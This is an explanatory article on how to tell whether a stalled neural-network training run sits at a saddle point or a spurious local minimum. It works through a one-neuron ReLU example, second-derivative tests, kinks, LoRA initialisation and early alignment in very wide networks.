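# Saddle points and spurious local minima in neural-network training: how to tell which one a run is stuck at

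## What is the difference between a saddle point and a spurious local minimum?

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, a program changes the weights until the outputs agree as well as possible with known answers on a set of training examples. The loss is a single number that measures the remaining disagreement. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write it as

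F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is a penalty such as the squared difference. The sum runs over the n examples. These stay the same throughout training, so the loss is a function of the weights alone. One can picture it as a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight and the loss as the height.

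Training sometimes stalls even though a much lower loss is possible. The run may be at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close by. Or it may be at a spurious local minimum, where no nearby point has lower loss but some point farther away does. Both look like a flat line on a plot of loss against time.

### How training moves through the landscape

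The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent steps the other way, updating the weights by θ ← θ − η∇F(θ), where ∇F is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights obey dθ/dt = −∇F(θ) and the loss never rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, so its steps take little computation and are correct on average, but noisy.

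Gradient flow is deterministic once the starting weights are drawn at random, so this random initialisation determines where the run ends. The basin of attraction of a point, or of a set of points, is the set of starting weights from which training ends there. If a basin has zero volume, just as a line has zero area in a plane, a random start will almost surely miss it.

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(t, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

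### Minima, maxima and saddles

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Gradient descent that starts exactly there does not move. Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele point out in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks* that, for a general loss function, theory typically guarantees only that gradient descent will reach some stationary point.

A local minimum is a point where no other point in some small neighbourhood has lower loss. Nearby points may have equal loss, so every point on a flat floor is a local minimum. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere, and a local minimum is spurious if lower loss exists elsewhere.

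Even a network with one neuron can have flat spurious minima. Suppose the neuron has input weight w and output weight v, and the only training example has input 1 and answer 1, so the loss is (1 − v·max(w, 0))². If w is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the loss is 1, and small changes to v or w leave it at 1. All these points are therefore local minima, and they are spurious because v = w = 1 gives a loss of zero. A neuron that outputs zero on every training example, and so receives no gradient, is called dead.

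A saddle point is a stationary point with both lower and higher loss at points arbitrarily close to it. *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* (2018) also counts local maxima among the strict saddles defined below, but this difference matters little for the networks discussed here. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) prove that with one hidden layer, a local maximum can occur only where the network outputs zero on every training example.

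### The second-derivative test

The textbook way to tell a minimum from a saddle uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss curves upward along directions with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative eigenvalues.

The gradient of x² + y² is (2x, 2y), which is zero only at the origin. The Hessian is diagonal with both entries equal to 2, so the surface curves upward in every direction and the origin is a minimum. For x² − y², an example from LMU Munich's *Optimization in Machine Learning*, the gradient is (2x, −2y), which is also zero only at the origin, but the Hessian's diagonal entries are 2 and −2. The surface rises from the origin along x and falls along y, so the origin is a saddle point.

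The same rule works in any number of dimensions. If all eigenvalues at a stationary point are positive, the point is a local minimum. If even one is negative, the point is not a minimum. A saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is called a strict saddle.

The rule relies on a second-order approximation of the loss. Near a stationary point, a small displacement d changes the loss by ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, plus terms of third and higher order. The quadratic term outweighs the rest along a direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, but it vanishes when the eigenvalue is zero, so the higher-order terms determine how the loss changes.

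The gradient and Hessian at a critical point cannot always distinguish a minimum from a saddle. For example, the functions x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have gradients (2x, 4y³) and (2x, −4y³), which are both zero at the origin. Their Hessians have diagonals (2, 12y²) and (2, −12y²), which both become (2, 0) at the origin. But the first function has a minimum there, while the second has a saddle, because it falls to −0.0001 at (0, 0.1). A saddle like this one, whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, is called non-strict.

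*On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (2020) criticizes some authors for calling every point with zero gradient and zero Hessian a spurious local minimum, since such a point may well be a saddle. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) notes that finding a local minimum of an arbitrary function is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time in all cases.

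Zero eigenvalues also arise in very simple models. A chain of two weights with loss (1 − ab)² has a strict saddle at a = b = 0, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and −2. With a third weight, the loss becomes (1 − abc)² and the whole Hessian at the origin is zero, although the loss still falls from 1 to about 0.998 at a = b = c = 0.1. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) covers the general case of linear networks, which have no activation function and simply multiply weight matrices. Every saddle is strict in a linear network with one hidden layer, but non-strict saddles appear with two or more. Under mild conditions these networks have no spurious local minima, so any plateau above the global minimum must have some other cause.

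### Why strictness matters to a run

Suppose gradient flow starts a distance ε from the saddle along the downhill direction y. On x² − y², the distance grows exponentially and reaches 1 after ½ ln(1/ε). On x² − y⁴, the slope near the saddle is much smaller, so reaching 1 takes (1/ε² − 1)/8. With ε = 0.001, these times are about 3.5 and 125,000.

Achour and colleagues saw a difference of this kind in a linear network of depth 5. They started it near saddles of both types, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm, and trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The runs left strict saddles quickly but typically spent many epochs (passes through the training data) near non-strict ones. Someone who stopped such a run early could mistake the plateau for a global minimum.

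Strictness also affects the basin of attraction. On x² − y², gradient flow reaches the saddle only from starts with y exactly zero, which form a line with no area. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) recall in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* that the starts leading to a strict saddle always have zero volume, and that classical results don't settle the question in general for non-strict saddles. The remark in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) that a network has a vanishingly small probability of reaching a saddle exactly is therefore safe for strict saddles, but not for all non-strict ones. One exception is the one-variable function x³, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* uses as an example of a saddle. Its slope is zero at x = 0 and positive on both sides, so gradient flow converges to the saddle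 from every positive start, which is half the line.

Something similar happens in an actual network. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) considers two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights 1 and −1, trained to learn a linear function with weight vector a. Depending on the starting weights, gradient descent either reaches the global minimum or stalls at a non-strict saddle, where the neurons' input weights are a and 2a.

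### Kinks in ReLU networks

So far we have assumed that the loss is smooth. But the slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the loss has a kink wherever some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero on some training example. At such a kink, the loss may have no gradient, and the Hessian needed for the test does not exist.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) show in *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* that if M data points sit at a kink, the directions leading away from that setting of the weights can fall into as many as 2^M regions, each with its own slopes and curvatures. They warn against ignoring the creases in the loss surface where this happens, even though the creases have zero volume, because stationary points are exceptional too and can lie on them. Wu and colleagues add that gradient flow often runs into creases during training.

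Points where the loss is not differentiable can still be classified by their one-sided slopes. Wu and colleagues call a point stationary if the loss has no negative slope in any direction leading away from it. The function |x + y| has a minimum at the origin, at the bottom of a sharp fold. The function |x| + y|y| has a saddle there, since the loss rises as y² for positive y and falls as −y² for negative y. Their example shows how a run can get stuck at such a saddle. If y starts positive, each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η below ¼, y never becomes negative, so the run never reaches the side where the loss falls.

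### Three things people mean by "stuck"

A run can be stuck because the weights have converged to a bad point and will stay there, or because they are passing a saddle so slowly that the loss hardly changes for a long time. Wu and colleagues recorded both in a single run. They trained 50 hidden ReLU neurons on five examples, from starting weights very close to zero, and the loss curve showed three plateaus. The first two were saddles, which the weights left at about epochs 42,000 and 152,000. The weights were still on the third plateau when training stopped at epoch 500,000. Small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss, and a theorem in the same paper confirms that the run had reached a local minimum. The loss curve was flat at both epoch 100,000 and epoch 300,000, but further training lowered the loss substantially only in the first case.

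How long a run waits depends on how close it comes to the saddle. For two-layer linear networks, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives a waiting time near each saddle that grows like the logarithm of one over the starting scale, after which the run moves quickly to the next saddle. This is the same logarithm as in the x² − y² example.

A small gradient does not prove that a stationary point is near. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of tanh(x), which has no stationary points but has a slope of only 0.0013 at x = 4, so descent from there is very slow.

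In the third sense of "stuck", the loss stops improving while the gradient stays well away from zero, so the run is not at a stationary point. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports this for ResNet-101, an image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. While the step size was constant, the loss levelled off and the gradient kept roughly the same size. One run, extended to 300 epochs, made no clear progress after about the 50th, and its gradient still did not shrink. Kinks cannot fully explain this, because the effect was even stronger in the language model Transformer-XL, which is smooth. On the smaller image collection CIFAR-10, however, the gradient did go to zero.

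Zhang and colleagues illustrate a possible mechanism with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose curvature is at most 100. In a bowl of curvature λ, each gradient descent step with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so a step size above 2/λ overshoots by more each time. For a curvature of 100, that limit is 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the run settles at a stationary point, but with 0.04 it jumps among a few points forever and its time-averaged loss stays constant. Real networks train near this limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue typically hovers just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over the long run.

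A large gradient can therefore occur whether the loss is stalled or still improving. In the ImageNet and GPT-2 runs of *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the gradient hardly fell, or even grew, while the loss kept improving.

### What the difference changes in practice

A tiny displacement is enough to escape a strict saddle, because any part of it that points downhill grows exponentially, and a run that is only passing near the saddle will leave it given time. Non-strict saddles can take much longer to escape. At a local minimum, no small displacement lowers the loss, so escaping requires moving the weights a long way, restarting from a new random initialization, or changing the network, for instance by making it wider. If the loss has stalled with a large gradient, the step size is the first thing to check. *AMUSE* (2026) describes the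 landscape as a river valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor, and reports an explanation that a lower step size late in training lets the weights settle onto that floor. The loss curve alone can't show which remedy applies, so choosing one requires tests on the stalled run itself.

Flat local minima complicate the rule about small displacements, though less than they first appear to. Sun and colleagues give a one-neuron network with the loss (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)², which has a spurious local minimum with loss 1 at v = w = 1. If w is shifted to 1.1 and held there, lowering v from 1 to −800 steadily reduces the loss to zero. But gradient descent with small steps instead pulls w back towards 1 while v changes by only about 0.0025, so the run settles at a nearby point on the same flat minimum, where the loss is still 1.

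## How do the starting weights decide the outcome in a network with one hidden neuron?

The one-neuron ReLU network from the previous section, whose only training example has input 1 and answer 1, has a saddle as well as spurious minima. It is also small enough to solve completely with pencil and paper. Write w for its input weight and a for its output weight, and halve the loss to simplify the slopes:

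L = ½(a·max(0, w) − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever w is positive and aw = 1. Whether gradient flow gets there depends only on where it starts.

### The equations and what they conserve

Where w is positive, the output is aw and falls short of the answer by r = 1 − aw. The loss is then ½r², with slopes −wr along a and −ar along w. Gradient flow moves against the slope, so the weights change at the rates

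a′ = w(1 − aw), w′ = a(1 − aw).

If w is negative, the neuron is dead and neither weight changes. The ReLU has a kink at w = 0, where common software sets its slope to zero.

Now take the difference of the squared weights. Its rate of change is

2aa′ − 2ww′ = 2aw(1 − aw) − 2aw(1 − aw) = 0,

so a² − w² never changes during training. On a plot with a and w as axes, each run follows a hyperbola, or a straight line if the constant is zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same law for linear networks and traced it to a symmetry: multiplying one weight by some factor and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. ReLU networks have this symmetry for positive factors. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the corresponding law for fully connected ReLU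 networks of any depth. At every hidden neuron, the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow.

With several inputs, w becomes a vector and its length ‖w‖ replaces |w|. A neuron is balanced if |a| = ‖w‖ and dominated if |a| > ‖w‖. Because a² − ‖w‖² is conserved, a balanced neuron stays balanced and a dominated neuron stays dominated. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that neither can therefore change the sign of its output weight. For a dominated neuron, a² can never fall below the positive constant a² − ‖w‖². For a balanced neuron, a could reach zero only if w did too, which would take infinitely long.

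### Three starts and where they lead

Suppose a starts negative and w positive. The output aw is negative although the answer is 1, so r is greater than 1. The equations then make a increase and w decrease, so both move towards zero, and the outcome depends on which reaches zero first.

*If w starts larger than |a|,* then w² = a² + k² throughout the run, where k² is the starting value of w² − a². This keeps w at or above k, so w is still positive when a reaches zero. At that point a′ = w, so a keeps rising, and both weights then grow until aw = 1. For example, the start (a, w) = (−0.3, 0.5) has k² = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Since aw = 1 at the end, a²(a² + 0.16) = 1, which gives a² ≈ 0.923. The run ends near (0.961, 1.041), with a loss of zero.

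*If |a| is larger than w,* the neuron is dominated, and a² = w² + c² throughout the run, where c is the starting value of √(a² − w²). So a cannot rise above −c. Since |a| is at least c and r is at least 1, w falls at a rate of at least c and reaches zero in finite time. At that moment a = −c, the output is zero, and the neuron dies. A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.3) has c = √0.16 = 0.4, so it stops at (−0.4, 0), where the loss is ½.

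*If the two weights are equal in size,* then a = −w throughout, so w′ = −w(1 + w²). The weights shrink roughly exponentially and converge to (0, 0), where the loss is also ½, but never reach it. From (−0.4, 0.4), the size of w falls to about 0.0025 by time 5.

| Start (a, w) | a² − w² | End point | Loss at the end | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0.5) | −0.16 | (0.961, 1.041) | 0 | global minimum |
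| (−0.5, 0.3) | 0.16 | (−0.4, 0) | ½ | spurious local minimum |
| (−0.4, 0.4) | 0 | (0, 0) | ½ | saddle |

The starts (a, w) = (−0.3, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.3) give the same output, −0.15, and the same loss, about 0.661. Replacing (a, w) with (−w, −a) turns one start into the other and leaves the equations unchanged, so the loss curves coincide until both reach ½ at about time 0.65. In the first run, a crosses zero at that moment and the loss keeps falling. In the second, the neuron dies. The sign of a² − w² can be used to predict which run will succeed before training begins, but the loss up to that moment cannot.

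A dominated neuron can still learn. From (0.5, 0.3), where a is positive, the run reaches aw = 1. The problem is an output weight that has the wrong sign and cannot change it. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, find that ReLU networks can learn useful features faster when their output weights start larger than their input weights.

### What the ReLU has to do with it

Without the ReLU, the output would be aw for negative w too, and the dominated run would continue past w = 0 to (−1.041, −0.961), where the product of the weights is 1. Saxe and colleagues show that for such a linear neuron, the line a + w = 0 separates the basins of two branches of solutions, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Only starts on the line lead to the saddle. Kunin and colleagues extend this to a linear neuron with many inputs, where all starts except a set of zero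 volume reach a global minimum. The ReLU removes the negative branch, so runs that would have reached it stop at the edge of the flat region instead.

With more than one training example, a neuron can also fail without dying completely. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case with one ReLU neuron and two examples with positive answers. The two input vectors point in broadly opposite directions, and the neuron starts slightly active on one example and slightly inactive on the other. Only the active example produces a gradient, and each step towards fitting it pushes the weighted sum on the other example further below zero. Gradient descent therefore converges to a local minimum where the network does not fit the inactive example.

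### Why one end point is a minimum and the other a saddle

Close to (−c, 0), a is negative. If w is zero or negative, the loss is ½. If w is positive, the output is negative and the loss is ½(1 + |a|w)², which is more than ½. No nearby point has lower loss, so (−c, 0) is a local minimum.

Close to (0, 0), a can have either sign. At (0.1, 0.1) the output is 0.01 and the loss is 0.490, while at (−0.1, 0.1) the output is −0.01 and the loss is 0.510. The loss can also go either way at any smaller distance, so the origin is a saddle. The loss has no Hessian there because the origin lies on the kink, so the definition of a strict saddle does not apply. But where w is positive, the second derivatives near the origin approach those of −aw, whose Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. A run that starts just off the saddle in a downhill direction on that side therefore moves away exponentially fast, as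 it would from a strict saddle.

Wu and colleagues give a test that tells the two points apart without second derivatives. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no "escape neuron". An escape neuron has an output weight of zero, and its input weights can move in some direction that makes its activity useful for reducing the remaining error. At (0, 0) the hidden neuron is an escape neuron, because a slightly positive w switches it on and a slightly positive a then lowers the loss. It isn't one at (−c, 0), because its output weight there is −c.

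### Kicking the weights away from each point

A run reaches a solution exactly when it starts with w > 0 and a + w > 0. If both weights are positive, they move along their hyperbola to aw = 1, whether aw starts below or above 1. If a is negative, w has to be larger than |a|. These starts fill a 135° wedge with its corner at the origin, running from the positive a-axis to the line a = −w.

Suppose a run has converged to the saddle at (0, 0) and a tiny random kick displaces it, with all directions equally likely. The kick lands the run in the wedge, which leads to the solution, with probability 135/360, or 3/8. Half of all directions make w negative, which kills the neuron at once. The remaining 45° give w > 0 and a < 0 with |a| > w, and the neuron dies soon afterwards. Even the smallest kick therefore gets the run off the saddle, but with probability 5/8 the run ends at a spurious local minimum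 with loss ½, which is a worse trap than the saddle.

From (−c, 0), a kick also has to reach the wedge. The nearest point on the wedge's border is (−c/2, c/2), at a distance of c/√2, so any shorter kick fails whatever its direction. In the example with c = 0.4, the minimum length is 0.283. A longer kick still has to point towards the wedge. At length 0.4, one direction in four reaches it, and the chance of reaching it stays below 3/8 however long the kick is.

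This minimum applies only to a single kick. If a run at (−0.4, 0) receives three kicks of (0.1, 0.1), each only 0.141 long, and has time to settle after each one, the neuron dies again at about (−0.283, 0) after the first kick and at about (−0.153, 0) after the second. The third kick carries the run over the line a + w = 0. Such a sequence needs luck, because a kick that makes w negative leaves the neuron dead where it lands. Similarly, general theorems on noise guarantee escape from strict saddles, but these guarantees do not extend to local minima.

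### Several neurons at once

When the outputs of m such neurons are added together, r becomes 1 minus the total output. Each neuron still follows its own hyperbola. The shared factor r never changes sign and affects only how fast the neurons move. If all m neurons start at zero and each receives its own small random kick, the network succeeds if at least one lands in the wedge, because that neuron keeps growing until the total output is 1. The probability that every neuron misses the wedge and the network fails is (5/8)^m, which is 62.5% for one neuron, 9.5% for five and 0.9% for ten.

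Adding neurons does not give the same protection at the local minimum. If all m neurons are at (−0.4, 0) and no perturbation is longer than 0.28, they all die again, however large m is.

The figure for ten neurons is also a best case, because a single neuron can fit all the data in this example. Boursier and Flammarion prove that with three training examples, even arbitrarily wide networks can get stuck at a positive loss if their starting weights are small enough.

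### When the two weights start out equal in size

Ordinary initialisation draws a and w independently from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. The starts that lead to the saddle lie on the line a = −w, which has no area, so the probability of drawing one is zero. If both weights come from the same distribution and it is symmetric about zero, 3/8 of runs reach the solution. Half are dead from the start because w is negative, and the remaining 1/8 die during training. The initialisation scale does not change these fractions, because the borders between the regions are straight lines through the origin and multiplying both weights by the same positive factor keeps a start in the same region.

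Theorists nevertheless often choose balanced starts, because each output weight then keeps its sign, which makes training easier to analyse. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (2022) and *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) both use them. Kunin and colleagues note that a series of earlier studies of how two-layer networks learn from small weights also assumed balance or near-balance. In the one-neuron network, a balanced start can be made by drawing w at random and setting a to |w| or −|w| with equal probability. Half the runs then start dead, a quarter reach the solution, and a quarter converge to the saddle, an outcome that otherwise has probability zero.

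The finite steps of real gradient descent also preserve such an exact tie. Hofmann's *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) shows that each step multiplies a² − w² by 1 − (ηr)², where η is the step size, so a difference of zero stays zero. Rounding errors don't break the tie either, since ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a number and its negative in the same way. A nonzero difference shrinks a little at each step but keeps its sign as long as ηr is below 1. With a step size of 0.1, the run from (−0.5, 0.3) dies after seven steps at about (−0.385, −0.022), close to where gradient flow would end.

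In a network with one hidden neuron, gradient flow that starts at the saddle where all weights are zero stays there indefinitely, as *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) notes. The same problem comes up in LoRA, a method of adapting large language models that freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product BA of two small trainable matrices. In *Stable-LoRA*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) rule out starting with both A and B at zero, even though it would suit their stability analysis, because that point is a saddle with zero gradient, where training halts. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) finds the same stall under gradient flow and notes that Gaussian initialization avoids it almost surely.

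The usual remedy in LoRA is to set B to zero and draw A at random. The product is still zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the start, but B has a nonzero gradient and begins to move. The equivalent start in the one-neuron network has a at zero and w positive, as in (0, 0.4). The successful run from (−0.3, 0.5) passes through this point on its way to the solution.

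## Does the same thing happen in very wide networks?

Very wide networks can get stuck too. Boursier and Flammarion found a three-example dataset on which ReLU networks with one hidden layer get stuck, however wide they are, if their weights start small enough. This happens because the neurons rearrange early in training, before the loss visibly changes.

### Early alignment

The network's output is h(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), summed over m hidden neurons. One input is always 1, so its weight acts as an adjustable offset. To start a run, Boursier and Flammarion draw each neuron's weights at random and multiply them by λ/√m, where λ is the initialisation scale. The factor 1/√m keeps the sum of all aⱼ² at or below λ² at every width. They also require |aⱼ| ≥ ‖wⱼ‖, so every neuron is balanced or dominated and its output weight keeps its sign.

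If λ is small, the output is close to zero at first, and the error on each example is simply its answer yₖ. For the loss L = (1/2n) Σ (h(xₖ) − yₖ)², each neuron then approximately obeys

w′ = a·D(w), a′ = w·D(w), with D(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ,

where the last sum runs only over the examples on which the neuron is active. Dividing w by a gives an equation for the neuron's direction u = w/a:

u′ = D(w) − (u·D(w))u.

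The scale λ does not appear in this equation, so small weights turn as fast as larger ones. Growing takes longer, because the output weight can increase by at most a factor of exp(D_max·t) in time t, where D_max is the greatest length of D(w). Growth from λ to order 1 therefore takes at least about ln(1/λ)/D_max. If λ is small enough, most neurons settle on a direction long before they are large enough to affect the output.

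A neuron has few directions to settle on, because D(w) depends only on which examples the neuron is active on and so takes finitely many values when no example lies exactly on the neuron's kink. A positive neuron, meaning one with a positive output weight, turns towards D(w). If this changes which examples it is active on, D(w) changes and the neuron turns towards the new vector. It settles when it points along its own D(w). Negative neurons, those with a negative output weight, turn away from D(w) instead. Boursier and Flammarion call a nonzero D(w) extremal if either it or its negative activates exactly the same examples as w.

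Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018 with heuristic arguments for infinitely small weights. Boursier and Flammarion proved it for a finite λ. By time ε·ln(1/λ)/D_max, for any fixed ε below ⅓, all neurons are still small, and nearly all of them either point along an extremal vector or are dead. The exceptions start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way and can take arbitrarily long to turn around. The proof assumes that w·D(w), as a function of direction alone, has no saddle points, which is always true for two-dimensional inputs.

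### Three examples and a single direction

In the trapping datasets, the inputs lie near −1, 0 and 1 and the answers near 1, 0 and 1, so the points form a V. These values can vary within small ranges, so the datasets fill a region of positive volume. All the answers are positive, and any two input vectors are less than 90° apart once the constant input 1 is included. There is therefore only one extremal vector, D* = ⅓(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + y₃x₃).

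Boursier and Flammarion prove that for any such dataset there is a threshold on λ below which gradient flow always converges, at every width, to the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared error on the three points. No straight line passes through all three points of a V, so the final loss is positive.

The proof divides the run into three phases. During alignment, every positive neuron that is active on at least one example turns towards D*. None is slow to turn on this data, because none starts out pointing away from its own D(w). The other positive neurons are dead. Meanwhile, the negative neurons' output weights shrink.

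In the second phase the aligned neurons grow. They are active on all three examples, so their ReLUs act as the identity on the training data and together the neurons behave like one linear function. They grow slowly for a time of order ln(1/λ), then rapidly for a short time, which brings the network close to the least-squares line. Their common direction changes during the rapid growth, since D* is generally not the direction of the line. Much of the proof shows that the neurons stay aligned with each other as this direction changes.

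In the third phase, the weights converge exponentially to their limit. The proof uses a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, in which the squared norm of the gradient is at least a positive constant times the remaining gap in the loss. Boursier and Flammarion measure this gap from the loss of the line, which is positive, instead of from the global minimum as is usual.

The threshold on λ does not depend on width because neurons influence one another only through the network's output. At the start, that output is at most ‖x‖·Σaⱼ² ≤ λ²‖x‖ at any width, so each neuron aligns almost as if it were alone. The threshold depends only on properties of the data, such as the lengths of the inputs and the length of the shortest nonzero D(w), and on a constant that limits how bad a neuron's initial direction can be. If the threshold shrank as the network widened, the theorem would not cover the infinite-width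 limit.

The initialisation scale made no difference to the one-neuron network, but it matters in a very wide network because it determines whether the neurons turn before they grow. Without the factor 1/√m, a very wide network enters the lazy regime, in which each weight barely changes and training reaches a global minimum. Boursier and Flammarion note that such networks learn no new features and may predict poorly on new data. They suggest that an intermediate scale is probably the best compromise in practice.

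### A run with 200,000 neurons

Boursier and Flammarion also trained a network on three points that don't meet the conditions of their theorem: x = −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with answers 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The network had 200,000 hidden neurons, a perfectly balanced start and λ = 10⁻³. After two million steps of gradient descent with step size 10⁻³, the weights had stopped moving and the network's output was the least-squares line.

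The line has a slope of −0.025/0.40625 ≈ −0.0615. With a mean input of −0.375 and a mean answer of 0.6667, its intercept is about 0.6436.

| x | Answer | Line | Residual (answer − line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.1 | 0.690 | 0.410 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.674 | −0.574 |
| 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.636 | 0.164 |

The loss is the sum of the squared residuals divided by 6, or about 0.0875. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 0.31.

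Two neurons would have been enough for a perfect fit. The function max(0, −4x − 1.9) + max(0, 1.28x + 0.64) passes through all three points. One neuron cannot do this, because its output only rises or only falls with x, while the answers do both. The network of 200,000 neurons ended up at the line, which is the best fit a single neuron can achieve. A neuron that fits the two left-hand points exactly and outputs zero on the third has a higher loss, 0.8²/6 ≈ 0.107.

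The network started with plenty of useful neurons. Both neurons in the perfect fit are active on some of the examples but not all. The input vectors (−0.75, 1) and (0.125, 1) are 44° apart, so the directions with this property fill two arcs of 44° each, or 24% of the circle. About 24,000 of the roughly 100,000 positive neurons pointed into these arcs at the start. Alignment then turned all of them towards D*, leaving no positive neurons in the arcs.

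### What an extra neuron does to the loss

Suppose the network has reached the line and we add a neuron with output a·max(0, wx + b), where w and b are now its two input weights. If its outputs on the three examples are dₖ and the residuals are rₖ, the loss changes by

−⅓ Σ rₖdₖ + ⅙ Σ dₖ².

The second term is never negative, so only the first can lower the loss. The first term equals −a·S, where S = ⅓ Σ rₖ max(0, wxₖ + b). The residuals of a least-squares line satisfy Σrₖ = 0 and Σrₖxₖ = 0, so S is easy to find in each case.

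| Examples on which the neuron is active | S |
|---|---|
| none, or all three | 0 |
| only x = −0.75 | 0.137 × its sum wx + b there |
| only x = 0.125 | 0.055 × its sum there |
| x = −0.75 and −0.5 | 0.055 × the size of its (negative) sum at x = 0.125 |
| x = −0.5 and 0.125 | 0.137 × the size of its (negative) sum at x = −0.75 |

No neuron can be active on the middle point alone or on the two outer points alone, because wx + b changes sign at most once as x increases. S is therefore never negative. The line is too high only at the middle point, and a neuron cannot lower the output there without also lowering it at an outer point, where the line is already too low.

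So a neuron with a negative output weight never lowers the loss, whatever its size and direction. A small neuron with a positive output weight lowers the loss whenever S is positive. For example, the neuron max(0, −2x − 1) outputs 0.5 at x = −0.75 and zero at the other two points. With an output weight of 0.1, it lowers the loss from 0.0875 to 0.0811, and with −0.1 it raises the loss to 0.0948.

### Saddle or local minimum?

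These signs determine what kind of point the run has reached. Suppose all the neurons started out dominated. Then every output weight is still nonzero at the end, so small changes to the weights cannot flip its sign. The positive neurons are either active on all three examples or dead on all three, and small changes don't alter that either. Small changes can therefore only alter the line or add neurons with negative output weights. Neither lowers the loss, because Σrₖdₖ is zero for any change to the line, so the end point is a spurious local minimum.

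The outcome can be different with balanced neurons. A balanced neuron with a negative output weight can shrink towards zero, as one did in the one-neuron network that started at (−0.4, 0.4). If the limit contains such a zero neuron, the end point is a saddle, because an arbitrarily small change can lower the loss by giving that neuron a positive output weight and a direction with S > 0. Boursier and Flammarion say only that balanced starts can produce zero neurons. If no neuron shrinks all the way to zero, the argument for dominated neurons applies again and the run ends at a local minimum.

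A run that starts with ‖w‖ > |a| can avoid the trap, because a negative output weight can then cross zero, as in the one-neuron network. Since a′ = S, the weight increases where S is positive, and once it crosses zero the neuron grows in a useful direction. Boursier and Flammarion report that on the three-example data, such sign changes keep all directions covered in the infinite-width limit, and the run reaches a global minimum.

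| Start | Negative output weights | End point on the three-example data |
|---|---|---|
| dominated, \|a\| > ‖w‖ | stay away from zero | spurious local minimum |
| balanced, \|a\| = ‖w‖ | can shrink to zero | saddle if a neuron ends at zero, otherwise a local minimum |
| unbalanced, with \|a\| < ‖w‖ for some neurons | can become positive | global minimum |

Ordinary random starts belong in the last row. If a neuron's output weight and its two input weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian, then |a| < ‖w‖ with probability 1/√2, or about 71%.

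Such starts can still fail on other data. In a second experiment, Boursier and Flammarion drew 40 inputs between −1 and 1 and used a network with eight neurons to generate the target outputs, so zero loss was possible. They trained another very wide network on this data, starting from independent Gaussian weights. Its neurons still pointed in all directions when the first group began to grow, because those with |a| < ‖w‖ can align much more slowly. But by the end of that growth, some important ranges of directions were empty. The network then behaved like one with four neurons, and finally like one with five. It never learned two small bumps in the target function, because no neurons were left in the directions needed to fit them.

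Whether the end point is a saddle or a local minimum can depend on tiny distances. In the run with 200,000 neurons, a typical neuron started with weights of a few millionths. About 38% of the positive neurons were dead from the start and never moved. Gradient descent never turns a dead neuron in a useful direction by itself, but doing so changes the weights by only a few millionths and opens a path to lower loss. Even if the end point is a local minimum, there may be points with lower loss only that far away.

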